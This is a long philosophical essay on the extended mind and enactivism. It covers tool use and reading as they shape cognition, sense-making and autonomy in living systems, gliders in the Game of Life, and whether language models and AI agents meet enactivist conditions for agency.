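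So using a tool can change how the brain controls and locates the arm, and the change lasts after the person stops using the tool. This doesn't show that the grabber became part of anyone's mind, since the effect appeared after people had put it down. They also may not have noticed the change, because someone can point to the wrong spot without feeling that her arm has grown.

Some researchers suspect that the changes in near-body space only reflect attention moving to the tip of the tool. Martel and her co-authors point to evidence against this. After people had used a tool, their skin responded differently to a needle approaching any part of the tool, not just the tip, and training their attention alone did not extend the space. But another experiment extended it without a tool, by repeatedly pairing a touch on the hand with a sound some distance away. The extension may therefore depend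 on a regular link between distant events and sensations in the hand. That would fit sensorimotor enactivism, which holds that perceiving depends on mastering such regularities.

### What reading does to hearing

Reading is a technique rather than a handheld tool, and learning it changes the brain. In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults, and 31 had learned at school as children. Earlier studies had mostly compared people who went to school with people who didn't, so they couldn't separate the effects of reading from those of schooling. Including people who learned to read as adults allowed the researchers to separate them.

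The better people read, the more strongly a small area on the underside of the left hemisphere responded to strings of letters, and reading skill accounted for almost half of the variation in that response. Reading also affected how people processed speech. A region just behind the main hearing area responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in literate participants as in illiterate ones. When readers had to judge whether a sound was a real word, their letter area also became active, even though they had nothing to read. Most of these effects also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults.

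Because the researchers compared different people at one time, something other than reading could explain some of the differences. For example, better readers also responded more to faces and houses, but this turned out to depend on whether people lived in the city or the country. Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* by randomly assigning five-year-olds to thirty hours of lessons, over two weeks, in either letters or spoken language. The children's visual responses to words, compared with pictures of cars, then changed differently in the two groups. This is good evidence that teaching causes changes, but it doesn't show much about how reading develops, because most of the difference came from a drop in the spoken-language group, and the small rise in the letter group could have been chance.

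Dehaene and his colleagues also found slightly weaker responses to faces in the readers' letter area, and wondered whether reading makes people worse at recognizing faces. Yeatman's group found no such trade-off. *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, describes a study in which Alexis Hervais-Adelman and colleagues found that the areas for faces, houses and tools were no smaller in readers and had not moved.

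What people can do with speech sounds gives evidence of how they hear them, which a brain scan can't show. Most readers can easily take the first sound off "plate" to get "late", but adults who never learned an alphabet usually find such tasks very hard. Learning to write words down seems to let people hear parts in them that they could not pick out before.

### Noë on practices that change what they depict

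In *The Entanglement* (2023), Alva Noë argues that writing is one of many practices that change the activities they display. People talk, dance and look at things skillfully without much thought about how they do it. Writing, choreography and pictures put these activities on display, and people then carry them on in light of what they have seen. Someone who has watched a lot of choreographed dancing will dance differently at a wedding. Someone who grew up with landscape paintings or photographs may see a hillside as a view. Once people can write, they come to think of speech as a string of words that one can get right or wrong, and they talk accordingly. Noë calls an activity and its display entangled because they can no longer be separated.

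The research on literacy supports his claim about writing, but his wider thesis is harder to test. He believes that people have always reflected on what they do and changed it as a result, so there is no group unaffected by this to compare with everyone else. Even the illiterate adults in Dehaene's study lived among street signs, forms and people who read. This makes the thesis more plausible as a description of human life but less useful as a hypothesis, because it is hard to say what would count against it.

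### Affecting the mind and being part of it

People often confuse three claims about tools: that they affect thinking, that they can become part of it, and that they change what people can experience. Coffee affects thinking, but people don't regard it as part of the mind. Galileo's telescope let him see moons nobody had seen before, whether or not it was part of his mind.

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended the claim that tools can be parts of a mind. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record what he needs to know. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Inga, who also wants to go, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he too believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up. They don't extend this to every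 book on a shelf. Otto's notebook is different because he always has it with him, finds things in it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote down only what he had already accepted.

In 2009, Clark argued that conscious experience probably depends on what happens inside the head, even if memory and reasoning sometimes extend beyond it.

The studies of grabbers and reading show that tools and techniques affect thinking, and give some support to the idea that techniques change what people can experience. Only the work on noise in hand movements bears directly on whether a tool becomes part of the mind. Nie and her co-authors call their result direct support for the extended mind. *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems* draws a similar conclusion from the arm movements of people using a rod or an electronic sensing device to judge whether they could fit through openings of different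 widths. But two pendulum clocks on the same beam also synchronize, and they form a single system in much the same sense. Critics such as Adams and Aizawa can accept that hand and mouse form one system and still deny that the mouse does any of the thinking.

### Rebuilding the world for machines

People also change their surroundings to suit their tools. Frank and colleagues argue that much apparent progress in AI comes from people simplifying the world until machines can manage it, rather than from engineers making machines that can cope with the world. Their example is self-driving cars, which they say operate only inside digitally fenced areas with extensive supporting infrastructure.

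Part of this description no longer fits robotaxi services. By the end of 2025, Alphabet's Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, and in three regions it also used freeways. The cars shared streets with cyclists, delivery vans and roadworks, and the cities had not rebuilt those streets for them. But the cars stayed inside areas that Waymo had mapped in detail, and they could request advice from remote staff. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many of the traffic lights. The cars sent staff so many requests to confirm what to do that a backlog built up, and some cars sat blocking junctions.

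The fence and the remote staff are real limits, and the blackout shows how much the service could depend on them. It is harder to conclude from this that the cars have no understanding of driving. Human drivers can't manage without lane markings, curbs and traffic lights either, and nobody infers that they understand nothing. The relevant test is how well a driver copes when such aids fail. The cars did badly in the blackout, but engineers can work on such failures, and a better record next time would weaken the argument that the cars don't understand driving.

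### Thinking with generative AI

Clark applied his view to generative AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He thinks humans have always built thinking systems out of brains, bodies and whatever else is useful, and he compares today's fears about AI with Plato's worry that writing would ruin people's memory. One of his examples is Go, where human players began to make more original moves after programs surpassed them. He also thinks people need to learn when to trust these systems.

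That advice conflicts with a condition that defenders of the extended mind usually set. *The Over-Extended Mind* explains that they require a tool to be transparent, meaning that people use it without thinking about how. Language models sometimes make things up in the same fluent style they use for facts, so a sensible user keeps stopping to check. This makes the model more like the loose hammer than the good one. A careless user, who believes whatever appears, is closer to Otto. Clark could reply that checking can become second nature, as glancing in the mirror does for a driver, but for most users it probably hasn't yet.

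In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, Noller (2025) goes further than Clark by arguing that language models help to shape the purposes and norms of the lifeworld, and that they are neither quasi-persons nor mere instruments. He calls them "linguistic enactors" because they take part in human sense-making through dialogue rather than through a body. He also reports criticism of the idea that people and technology work in harmony. People reach for their phones against their better judgment and lose skills they no longer practice. Unlike Otto's notebook, many digital tools are designed by companies to make money from the people who use them.

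Barandiaran and Almendros think the notebook is the wrong model for a different reason, and speak of "midtended" agency, an idea that Barandiaran and Marta Pérez-Verdugo develop in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Midtended activity falls between what a person intends from within and what she does with external tools. Suppose a woman writing a letter of condolence types "I will always remember", and an AI system suggests "how he made everyone feel at home". The suggestion is true, and she accepts it. She had not intended to write that before she saw it, but now it is what she means. The system helped to form her intention, whereas Otto's notebook only gave him back what he had put in.

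Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe two ways in which such cases vary: how much context the system draws on, from the last few letters to everything the person has ever written, and how finely its contributions mix with hers. A finished draft that she reads and approves is more like a message from a colleague, while suggestions in the middle of a phrase arrive before she has settled on a thought. People have always taken phrases from friends and greeting cards, so the difference may be one of degree, but the system makes suggestions more often than most friends would.

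### Whether a part can understand

Even if a language model becomes part of how someone thinks, it doesn't follow that the model understands anything. A woman's hippocampus, a structure deep in her brain, helps her remember her wedding, but it doesn't remember the wedding. Clark and Chalmers likewise credit the belief about the museum to Otto, not to his notebook.

Most of these authors treat AI the same way. Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model a "library-that-talks". They think that people can have genuine conversational experiences with it but that it has no purposes of its own. Noller, although he talks of enactors, wants societies to govern these systems as parts of extended human agency rather than as independent moral subjects. On both accounts, the purpose of the joint activity comes from the person's aims.

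This shows only that being part of someone's thinking isn't enough for understanding, not that the part understands nothing. An interpreter at a peace conference is part of how two diplomats communicate, and she understands both of them. She differs from the notebook because of something about her, not because of how closely she works with the diplomats. Anyone who says that a language model is a tool and not a knower therefore needs a reason that concerns the model itself. Such a reason is needed even more for AI agents that work for hours while the person who gave them the task is asleep, because the person and the agent then do very little together.

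Working with an AI system can also leave the human partner without understanding. A student who asks a model for a proof may hand in a correct one and be unable to explain why any line follows from the one before. In Husserl's terms, she can't reactivate the proof. If there is any understanding of it between them, it would have to be the model's.

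## Sense-making: how a living system comes to have a point of view

One reason enactivists deny that a language model understands anything is that nothing is good or bad for the model itself. If a phone falls into a lake, that is bad for its owner but not for the phone. Enactivists think that running out of sugar, however, is bad for a bacterium whether or not anybody cares about it. They trace all meaning back to this difference.

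The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in the 1960s that an organism's need to keep renewing itself gives it a concern for its own existence. In the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described how living things produce themselves. Evan Thompson joined the two ideas in *Mind in Life* (2007), drawing on a 2005 paper in which Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that self-production was not enough for sense-making.

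### Self-production and autonomy

Maturana and Varela wanted to define life by how living things are organized. Lists of features tend to misclassify things. If reproduction were on the list, for example, mules would not count as alive. Maturana and Varela proposed instead that living things are autopoietic, or self-producing. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, which continually regenerate the network through their interactions and mark the system off as a distinct unit in the space it occupies. A cell's metabolism makes the molecules that repair its membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's ingredients from drifting away. A crystal also organizes itself and may last far longer than any cell, but it doesn't keep producing its own parts once it has formed.

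Autonomy is a wider concept, which Varela used in 1979 to describe immune and nervous systems as well as cells. Di Paolo and Thompson define an autonomous system as one that is both operationally closed and precarious. To look for operational closure, they explain, a scientist could interfere with one process at a time and watch the others. She draws an arrow from one process to another if stopping the first makes the second stop. Unplugging an air conditioner stops temperature control, for example, while changing the thermostat setting only changes the room's temperature. If every process in a group has an arrow coming from another member and an arrow going to another member, the group is operationally closed. In a cell, arrows run both ways between the membrane and metabolism. An operationally closed group can still depend on things outside it. A plant needs the sun, but the sun would shine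 without plants, so it isn't part of the plant's network.

Precariousness means that each process in the group would stop or run down without the rest of the group, even if outside help remained. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast still ferments sugar. His glass vessel kept the ingredients together, as the membrane does in a living cell. But the juice stops fermenting within days, because nothing in the vessel replaces the enzymes as they break down. Di Paolo and Thompson conclude that an autonomous system is always decaying and always acting against its decay, for which it needs energy and materials from outside. Biologists can test for precariousness, unlike Searle's causal powers.

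### Why self-production was not enough

Autopoiesis has no degrees, so a starving cell is as autopoietic as a well-fed one until it falls apart. Autopoiesis therefore distinguishes at most between surviving and disintegrating, and can't explain how one living cell could be doing better than another. But hunger, danger and recovery all happen to things that are still alive, so Di Paolo concluded that a system with a point of view also needs adaptivity.

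His idea is easiest to explain with a space of possible states. Suppose that a set of quantities, such as energy, temperature and acidity, describes a system's condition at any moment. Each point in the space is one combination of their values, and the viable region contains the combinations in which the system can keep its organization. The system's life is a path through this region that ends when it crosses the edge. The concept of autopoiesis distinguishes only between being inside the region and being outside it, but danger depends on how near the edge is and whether the path is heading toward it. A system is adaptive if, in at least some circumstances, it distinguishes paths that approach the edge from paths that lead away, and acts to turn away from the edge when approaching it.

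Take a bacterium for which only energy, E, matters, and which dies when E reaches 0. It starts with 10 units, burns 1 a minute and gains 3 from each bit of sugar. If it finds r bits a minute, its energy changes at this rate:

dE/dt = 3r − 1

It breaks even if it finds a bit of sugar every three minutes. Without any sugar, it dies after ten minutes. In thin sugar, where it finds a bit every six minutes on average, it loses half a unit a minute and lasts about twenty minutes. In rich sugar, where it finds a bit every two minutes, it gains half a unit a minute.

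Two of these bacteria can each have 6 units of energy, one in thin sugar and one in rich. Both are alive, but the first has twelve minutes left and the second is recovering. An adaptive bacterium registers whether it is losing energy or recovering. If it starts with 10 units in thin sugar and swims into rich sugar after eight minutes, its energy falls to 6 and then returns to 10 over the next eight minutes. A bacterium that stayed put would be down to 2 by then.

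Real bacteria do something similar. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs broken by random tumbles. It tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so it drifts toward the source. Di Paolo and Thompson cite evidence that this behavior often depends on the cell's metabolism, contrary to what researchers assumed for decades. If it didn't, a bacterium would be responding to the chemical and not to how well it was doing. Some species, for example, ignore chemicals they can't digest, even ones that excite their sensors just as food does. Blocking a bacterium's ability to use one attractant stops it from swimming toward that attractant but not toward others. Matthew Egbert and colleagues reproduced much of this behavior in a 2010 computer model in which metabolism influenced swimming.

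This supports adaptivity in some bacteria but not in every case, because *E. coli* also swims toward certain chemicals it can't use. It seems to track a stand-in for food, much as people do when they enjoy saccharin. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) point out that an agent can stay viable by sensing an adequate stand-in, although such behavior may be more fragile.

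### From staying alive to understanding

A sugar molecule has the same structure whether or not anything eats it, but it is food only for something that needs it. In this sense, as Thompson (2011) argues in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, living beings bring forth significance by engaging with their surroundings. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A precarious system that maintains itself can continue to exist only under certain conditions.
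2. Those conditions set a standard of success and failure that is the system's own.
3. To relate to one's surroundings by such a standard is to make sense of them.
4. Understanding is a developed form of this sense-making.
5. Therefore a system with no such standard doesn't understand anything.

The first premise is close to true by definition. The second goes from what keeps a system going to what counts as success for it, and the fourth goes all the way from bacteria to people. The conclusion also depends on reading the third and fourth premises strictly, so that there is no other way to make sense of things and no other kind of understanding. Studying bacteria could show that living things have a simple form of meaning, but not that only living things have meaning.

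### A flame, a thermostat and a robot

A candle flame melts wax, which climbs the wick, turns to vapor and feeds the flame. The hot gas rises and draws in fresh air, which the flame also needs. Each of these processes stops if the others stop, so on a plain reading the flame is operationally closed and precarious. It also needs certain conditions to continue existing, and a strong draft violates them. Yet hardly anyone thinks a draft is bad for the flame. Frank and colleagues say that autonomy and agency distinguish life from dissipative structures, things such as flames and whirlpools that keep their form only while energy flows through them. But if the flame counts as autonomous, only agency can distinguish it from life. A flame flickers in a draft, but it does nothing to find shelter or more wax. Adaptivity therefore has to be part of the first premise, or the argument implies that flames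 have a point of view.

A thermostat has the opposite shortcoming. It detects that the room is getting too cold and acts before the temperature falls very far, but the householder decides what counts as too cold, and the thermostat itself will last just as well in a chilly room.

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low is a harder case. If it started with 10 units of charge, used 1 a minute and gained 3 at each visit to a charging point, its charge would follow the same equation as the bacterium's energy. When its charge reaches zero, the robot stops, but its wheels and circuits remain intact, and its owner can charge it next month. A bacterium without energy can't repair its membrane and soon disintegrates. Beer and colleagues call a limit on viability extrinsic when it comes from outside, as when a modeler declares that a simulated cell is dead below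 some concentration, and intrinsic when it arises from the system's own organization.

Stopping and restarting can't be the whole difference, because biologists can freeze bacteria, halting nearly all their internal activity, and revive them years later. Fitting the robot with a device that crushes its memory when the battery dies would make an empty battery fatal, but the standard would still come from whoever fitted the device. On the enactive view, the robot lacks any part in making itself. Froese and Ziemke (2009) argued in *Enactive artificial intelligence* that a robot's own self-producing activity would have to bring about its sensors, its motors and the mechanism that links them, and that nobody had yet built such a system.

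### A glider in the Game of Life

Researchers have completely worked out the intrinsic limits of one very simple system, the glider in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off, that all update together. An off cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbors are on, and an on cell stays on if two or three are. All other cells are off at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five on cells that regains its shape every four steps, each time one cell farther along a diagonal.

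Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist, treats the glider in the Game of Life as a toy model of self-production. The glider's "on" cells can produce the next pattern only if the cells around them are "off", so he counts those off cells as part of the glider and as its boundary. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (Beer, 2014), he tried all 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) settings of the 24 cells just outside the boundary. An undisturbed glider alternates between two forms, a wedge and a rocket. The wedge survives the next step in 72,440 of the settings and the rocket in 22,496, so more than 99 percent of settings destroy each form. When the rest of the grid starts empty and the surroundings then follow the game's rules, only 2,241 of the wedge's 72,440 settings let the glider last more than ten steps.

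Beer describes the destructive settings as "bad" for the glider and the others as "good". These categories aren't part of Conway's rules and exist only because gliders do. He then questions whether Di Paolo needed to add adaptivity. The wedge can survive more than three times as many settings as the rocket, so a disturbance that leaves the glider as a wedge leaves it better able to survive the next one. Self-production alone therefore seems enough for degrees of better and worse.

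That is a good answer to the complaint that self-production provides no scale. But an undisturbed glider alternates between wedge and rocket regardless of which form is safer against what is coming. Someone could discover the scale by working through all 16.8 million cases, but the glider doesn't use it. Di Paolo's requirement that the system act on the difference therefore does seem to add something. Beer replies that a system's ordinary dynamics can be enough for adaptivity, without a separate adaptive process. This is plausible for a bacterium, whose swimming is also just chemistry, but then adaptivity is a property that some self-producing systems have and gliders lack.

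Ten years later, Beer and colleagues computed the glider's viable region. They considered blocks of 78 cells, large enough to hold a glider and two rings of surroundings. About 144 quadrillion possible blocks contain a glider at the center, and the glider survives the next step in only 183 trillion of them. The rest are the edge of the region. Whether a glider is at the edge depends partly on the outer ring, which can't affect it until a step later, so the glider can't sense how close it is. The researchers also acknowledge that the edge depends partly on their choice to count any disruption as the end of the glider. If they counted a glider that broke up and immediately re-formed as the same one, the edge would lie elsewhere. This is a modest problem for the second premise, since the standard is supposed to belong to the system and not to the people who describe it. A defender can answer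 that death is real even though doctors disagree about exactly when a person has died.

Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, use the glider to distinguish three kinds of fragility: systemic (roughly, the whole can break up), processual (its processes can stop) and thermodynamic (its energy supply can fail). A glider illustrates all three, yet few people would say that it minds being destroyed. So either very simple systems can have the beginnings of a point of view, or fragility isn't enough to produce one.

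### Whether survival gives meaning

Dry weather keeps a sandcastle standing, but it isn't good for the sandcastle. Critics of the second premise can say that food, likewise, keeps bacteria going without being good for them. Enactivists reply that a bacterium, unlike a sandcastle, works to keep itself going. Jonas thought this was enough to speak of concern, and wrote that "the minimum concern is to be, i.e., to carry on being". But in the same passage, which Thompson (2011) quotes in *Reply to Commentaries*, Jonas says that "we impute concern" to such a being. Imputing concern is a decision about how to describe the being, and someone who described only its chemistry wouldn't be overlooking any measurement.

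Like the critics, Maturana and Varela at first regarded living things as machines without purposes, and held that purposes appear only in an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind and argued, in a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber, that organisms have purposes of their own. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living systems*, challenge his later view and question whether the organization of living things justifies talk of purpose and value.

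The best evidence for the enactivists may be that bacteria can make mistakes. When *E. coli* swims toward a chemical that it can't use, it seems to make a mistake by the standard of its own metabolism, whereas a sandcastle can't make mistakes at all. But the standard might instead come from natural selection, since the sensor exists because ancestors that had it found more food. Robert Van Gulick raised theories of this kind in his commentary on *Mind in Life*. Thompson answered that they treat organisms as if outside forces had shaped them for a function, and miss the way organisms produce themselves.

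The choice between these explanations matters for AI because training, like selection, keeps what worked and discards the rest. If such a history can set a standard, a language model could have a standard without having to keep itself alive. Thompson would call that standard extrinsic, since it comes from the people who designed the training. But natural selection also acts on an organism from outside, so those who think selection can set standards won't accept that an outside origin disqualifies one.

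Even if metabolism sets a standard, it doesn't follow that anything matters to the bacterium the way hunger matters to a person. Thompson says living things have a kind of inwardness that is a precursor to subjectivity, but he admits he hasn't shown how one leads to the other.

### Whether the system has to be alive

Thompson made clear in his reply to the philosopher Michael Wheeler that his position is more cautious than the view many people attribute to enactivists, that only living things can have minds. He defines life as autopoiesis plus adaptivity, and says that any system with autonomy and adaptivity makes sense of its surroundings. Since autopoiesis is one form of autonomy, every living thing is a sense-maker. To show that every sense-maker is alive, he would also have to show that autonomy always depends on autopoiesis, and he says he is unsure whether it does.

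Thompson considers ant colonies and immune systems autonomous although they are not autopoietic as wholes, but they do consist of autopoietic parts. Engineers might build a robot without such parts, whose sensing and moving sustained each other in a closed loop. But the robot would have to keep remaking whatever does its sensing and moving, and Thompson finds it hard to see how it could do that without something like a metabolism.

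The metabolism wouldn't have to use the chemistry of cells on Earth. Thompson distinguishes between a change of material and a change of mechanism. Artificial neurons that worked through the same electrical properties as natural ones would be the same mechanism in a new material, whereas a sundial and a digital watch tell the time by different mechanisms. He suspects that autonomy may allow new materials but no mechanism fundamentally different from autopoiesis. If he is right, a silicon creature that continually rebuilt itself could understand things, but a program on an ordinary server could not. His view is a conjecture about what engineers will be able to build, and it rests mainly on how hard it is to see how anything without a kind of metabolism could keep remaking its own parts.

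### Whether a program could be autonomous

Di Paolo and Thompson deny that a computer model of an autonomous system is autonomous, just as a model of a river isn't a river. They also doubt that ordinary programs can fully capture precariousness. A programmer can write a rule that makes a simulated membrane decay, but the rule itself doesn't decay. In a living cell, whatever keeps a process going is also liable to fail unless the rest of the cell maintains it.

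The comparisons with a river and a simulated storm work for a simulated bacterium but less well for a glider. A glider on a grid is a real glider, and when it breaks up, no original survives elsewhere. So it seems that a pattern in a computer can be fragile in its own right. It doesn't follow that the pattern is precarious in the full sense, because the computer goes on updating every cell in the grid whether or not the glider survives.

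In 2018, the philosophers Mario Villalobos and Joe Dewhurst argued that a physical Turing machine, a simple computer with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can be operationally closed. The head changes the tape, and the tape determines what the head does next. They also suggested that someone could design a precarious one. But if the head stops, the tape stays intact. The machine is therefore closed in a looser sense than Di Paolo and Thompson's, in which each process needs the others to continue at all.

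Other work makes the two traditions look less opposed. *Autopoiesis meets mechanistic computation* applies both traditions to a logic gate in the Game of Life, a pattern that gives an output only when it receives two inputs, and identifies parts of it as self-producing, computing or both. In *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, Mendes Gonçalves (2025) argues that autopoietic enactivism is a biological form of functionalism. This has some merit, because Maturana and Varela define life by its organization and leave the material open. He combines this enactivism with an account on which a mechanism computes because of its causal structure, whether or not its states mean anything. On that account, a living thing could compute without its life being merely symbol manipulation.

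If he is right, being computational doesn't stop a system from making sense of things. But the system still has to be autonomous, and a typical language model isn't obviously so. Its answers don't help maintain the chips it runs on or the numbers that govern its calculations, which is one reason Barandiaran and Almendros deny that it is an agent.

### From sugar to theorems

A bacterium has to find food to survive. The validity of a proof doesn't depend on whether it helps anyone survive, and a mathematician who skips dinner to finish a proof is putting it ahead of her body's needs. The fourth premise therefore needs an explanation of how concern for survival could develop into a grasp of something as unrelated to survival as validity.

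Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the rest of the metabolism. A sensor, for example, can respond to sugar before the cell's energy has changed. They think organisms needed a nervous system for their behavior to become more complex without a fixed limit. A well-fed cat will stalk a bird, which suggests that behavior can be far removed from immediate need. This creates a difficulty for enactivists, because the less an activity depends on metabolism, the less metabolism can explain what counts as doing it well.

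Thompson argues that later forms of sense-making transform the earlier ones rather than adding something to metabolism, so that human culture affects even how the body uses food. He calls this enrichment. In 2011 he said that if he were writing *Mind in Life* again, he would describe living as sense-making and treat cognition as one kind of it. Perception, memory, the use of signs and conceptual thought could then count as more demanding kinds of sense-making. This classification is reasonable, but it doesn't explain where the standard for a valid proof comes from.

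Some enactivists look for further standards in habits, which resemble living things in that they weaken without exercise and sustain themselves by leading people to repeat them. A mathematician's way of working could be such a habit. But a habit of careless reasoning can sustain itself just as well as a careful one, so its persistence can't be what makes reasoning good.

Di Paolo and Thompson say that abstract problem solving presupposes sense-making. This is surely true historically, since there would be no mathematics if no living thing had ever needed anything. But an AI system trained on human mathematics also depends on that history. Their claim counts against the system only if everyone who understands a theorem must personally have something at stake. One argument that they must is that a rule of proof doesn't guide someone who has no interest in getting the proof right. That seems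 fair, but such an interest is different from an interest in staying alive, and an AI system that checks its own steps and throws out a faulty lemma at least behaves as if it had the first. An enactivist can object that the system got its standard from the people who trained it, but children also learn what a proof is from their teachers. The enactivist still has to explain, by more than pointing out that the child is alive, why a child can make a teacher's standard its own while a machine can't do the same with a standard it got from training.

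## Agency: three conditions applied to AI systems

One possible answer is that the child is an agent and the machine isn't. This explains something only if "agent" has a fairly strict meaning, and in AI it usually doesn't. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors, which includes a thermostat. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that whether the word suits systems without goals of their own depends largely on how demanding a notion of agency one has in mind. Enactivists have a demanding one, and they define it in enough detail to check particular systems against it.

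### The three conditions

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde found that most existing definitions relied on words such as "action" and "goal", which need defining as much as "agent" does. The definitions shared the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. *Defining Agency* turned each part of this idea into a condition.

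First, the system must be an individual, meaning it marks itself off from its surroundings. Gas in a canister doesn't, because only the canister's walls determine where the gas ends. Nor do the desk, lamp and computer that an office worker thinks of as one "workplace", because she does the grouping. If everything owed its boundaries to an observer, each observer would need another observer to give her boundaries, and so on without end. So some things must mark themselves off, and organisms do it by producing themselves. No example fails this condition while meeting the other two, because norms must belong to an individual.

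The individual must also act by norms of its own. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual, and her tremor comes from her own nerves and muscles, but the tremor isn't aimed at anything and so can't succeed or fail. Barandiaran and his co-authors add that a system which only optimizes a function someone else has fixed is not a model of an agent.

Finally, the individual must be the source of what happens, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. A patient having his appendix out is an individual, and the operation serves the needs of his own body, but the surgeon is the one acting. It is surprisingly hard to say what being the source consists in. It can't be supplying the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor is it easy to find in statistics about what influences what, since a woman diving off a cliff and a woman falling off it move through the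 air in much the same way. The researchers' solution starts from two equations, in which S is the state of the system, E the state of its environment, and Q the conditions under which they interact:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

So far the two sides are on a par. The asymmetry comes from a third equation, which holds only for some stretch of time and in which p is one of the conditions in Q:

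Δp = H(S)

The diver's muscles push her off the rock, and gravity then pulls her down. Her own state changed the conditions of the interaction, whereas the state of the woman who slipped did not. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that modelers can often choose what to treat as such a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable. This is a weakness, because two people could agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it meets the third condition for agency.

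Together, the three conditions define an agent as a self-sustaining organization that regulates its exchange with its surroundings according to norms set by what it needs to survive. A bacterium that swims toward sugar meets this definition. The definition also makes agency relative to a particular interaction, so a surgical patient isn't the agent of his operation but is an agent when he later reaches for a glass of water.

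### From metabolism to habit

On this definition, being alive is enough for agency but isn't required. The self-sustaining network could consist of chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, or habits.

In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) compare a habit to a path across a field. People walk where the grass is short, and their walking keeps it short. To test whether behavior could sustain itself in this way, Egbert and Barandiaran simulated a robot with two motors and two light sensors. Its controller kept thousands of records of how the sensors and motors had changed in past situations. Each record had a weight that fell steadily but rose whenever the robot returned to a similar situation. Records with more weight had more influence on the robot's next movement.

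The researchers steered the robot toward a light for a while and then let it move on its own. It went on approaching the light for longer than the records could have lasted without renewal, because approaching the light kept returning it to the situations that renewed them. In another experiment, they started with 5,000 random records and no training. The robot still settled into repeated patterns, such as going around the light in a square with rounded corners.

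These habits last only as long as the robot performs them. In that respect they are a little like the candle flame, or the tornadoes that Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, does not call full agents. A single habit seems no better able to protect itself than a flame or a tornado. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether one habit could be enough for agency in this domain or whether it takes an ecology of habits.

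An ecology of habits is at least closer to human life. Barandiaran and Almendros use their own work as an example. A philosopher struggles to get a sentence right because she wants to write a good paper, and she wants that because being a philosopher is part of who she is, though her metabolism doesn't depend on the sentence. This helps with the earlier worry that careless reasoning can sustain itself as well as careful reasoning, since a careless habit may conflict with the rest of her life and give way. But a conspiracy theorist's habits can support one another just as firmly. A web of habits could explain why getting something right matters to a person, but it would leave open what makes it right.

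### The verdict on ChatGPT

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions to ChatGPT. It fails individuality because people build and maintain it, and its own activity doesn't produce or even directly affect it. It fails normativity because nothing is at risk for it and the error measure used to train it came from outside. ChatGPT could often identify its mistakes when asked but never noticed them unprompted, which they see as a symptom of this failure.

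Their verdict on asymmetry is mixed. A prompt starts the model, and they regard it as basically reactive, with no internal state. But each piece of text it produces becomes part of its next input, so it partly changes the conditions under which it continues. Notes, plans and tools extend this effect. They argue that its answers seem purposeful because it was trained on text that purposeful people wrote, and trained further to keep its answers within bounds people find sensible.

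Some of this evidence concerned models that were already old when they wrote.

### A chat model

Some language models can now check their own work, so the claim about mistakes no longer holds. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that stopped partway through a mathematics problem and reconsidered an earlier step without anyone asking it to. Engineers had rewarded correct final answers, and the checking developed during training. Chat models that reason before they answer now do this routinely. Rafiee and Sutton wrote in May 2026 that language models can't evaluate their own outputs without relying on external signals, which is too strong as a description of what a model does while working on a problem. The model's standard for what counts as a mistake did come from training, but an objection based on that origin needs a separate argument.

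The claim that models have "no internal state" also needs qualifying. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest asking a model to think of a number, keep it secret and do sums with it. A model that only writes its visible replies has nowhere to keep the number. One that first writes out its reasoning, hidden from the user, can record the number there and use it for as long as the software retains that text. Even older models stored intermediate results for the earlier part of a conversation, though the software could always recalculate them from the text. The weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training, still don't change during a conversation.

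A chat model does nothing until someone writes to it, but that doesn't disqualify it as an agent if a person who acts on a cue can still be the source of the action. Barandiaran points out that a whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule and can send millions of people to another country. He takes this to show that people move for reasons, since physically pushing them would take vastly more energy. A better reason to give an ordinary chat model a low mark is that it does little to change the terms of its exchange beyond asking a question or running a search.

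### An agent with tools and memory

Barandiaran and Almendros doubted that language models could work for long without supervision, because small errors pile up. Their example is a cake recipe carried out with 98 percent accuracy that ends with eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step goes right 98 percent of the time, errors are independent and none are repaired, a hundred-step job goes right from start to finish about 13 percent of the time. The figure rises to about 82 percent if the system catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors. Earlier systems did poorly on long jobs, but today's agents get through day-long software jobs, largely by running what they have written, reading the error messages and trying again.

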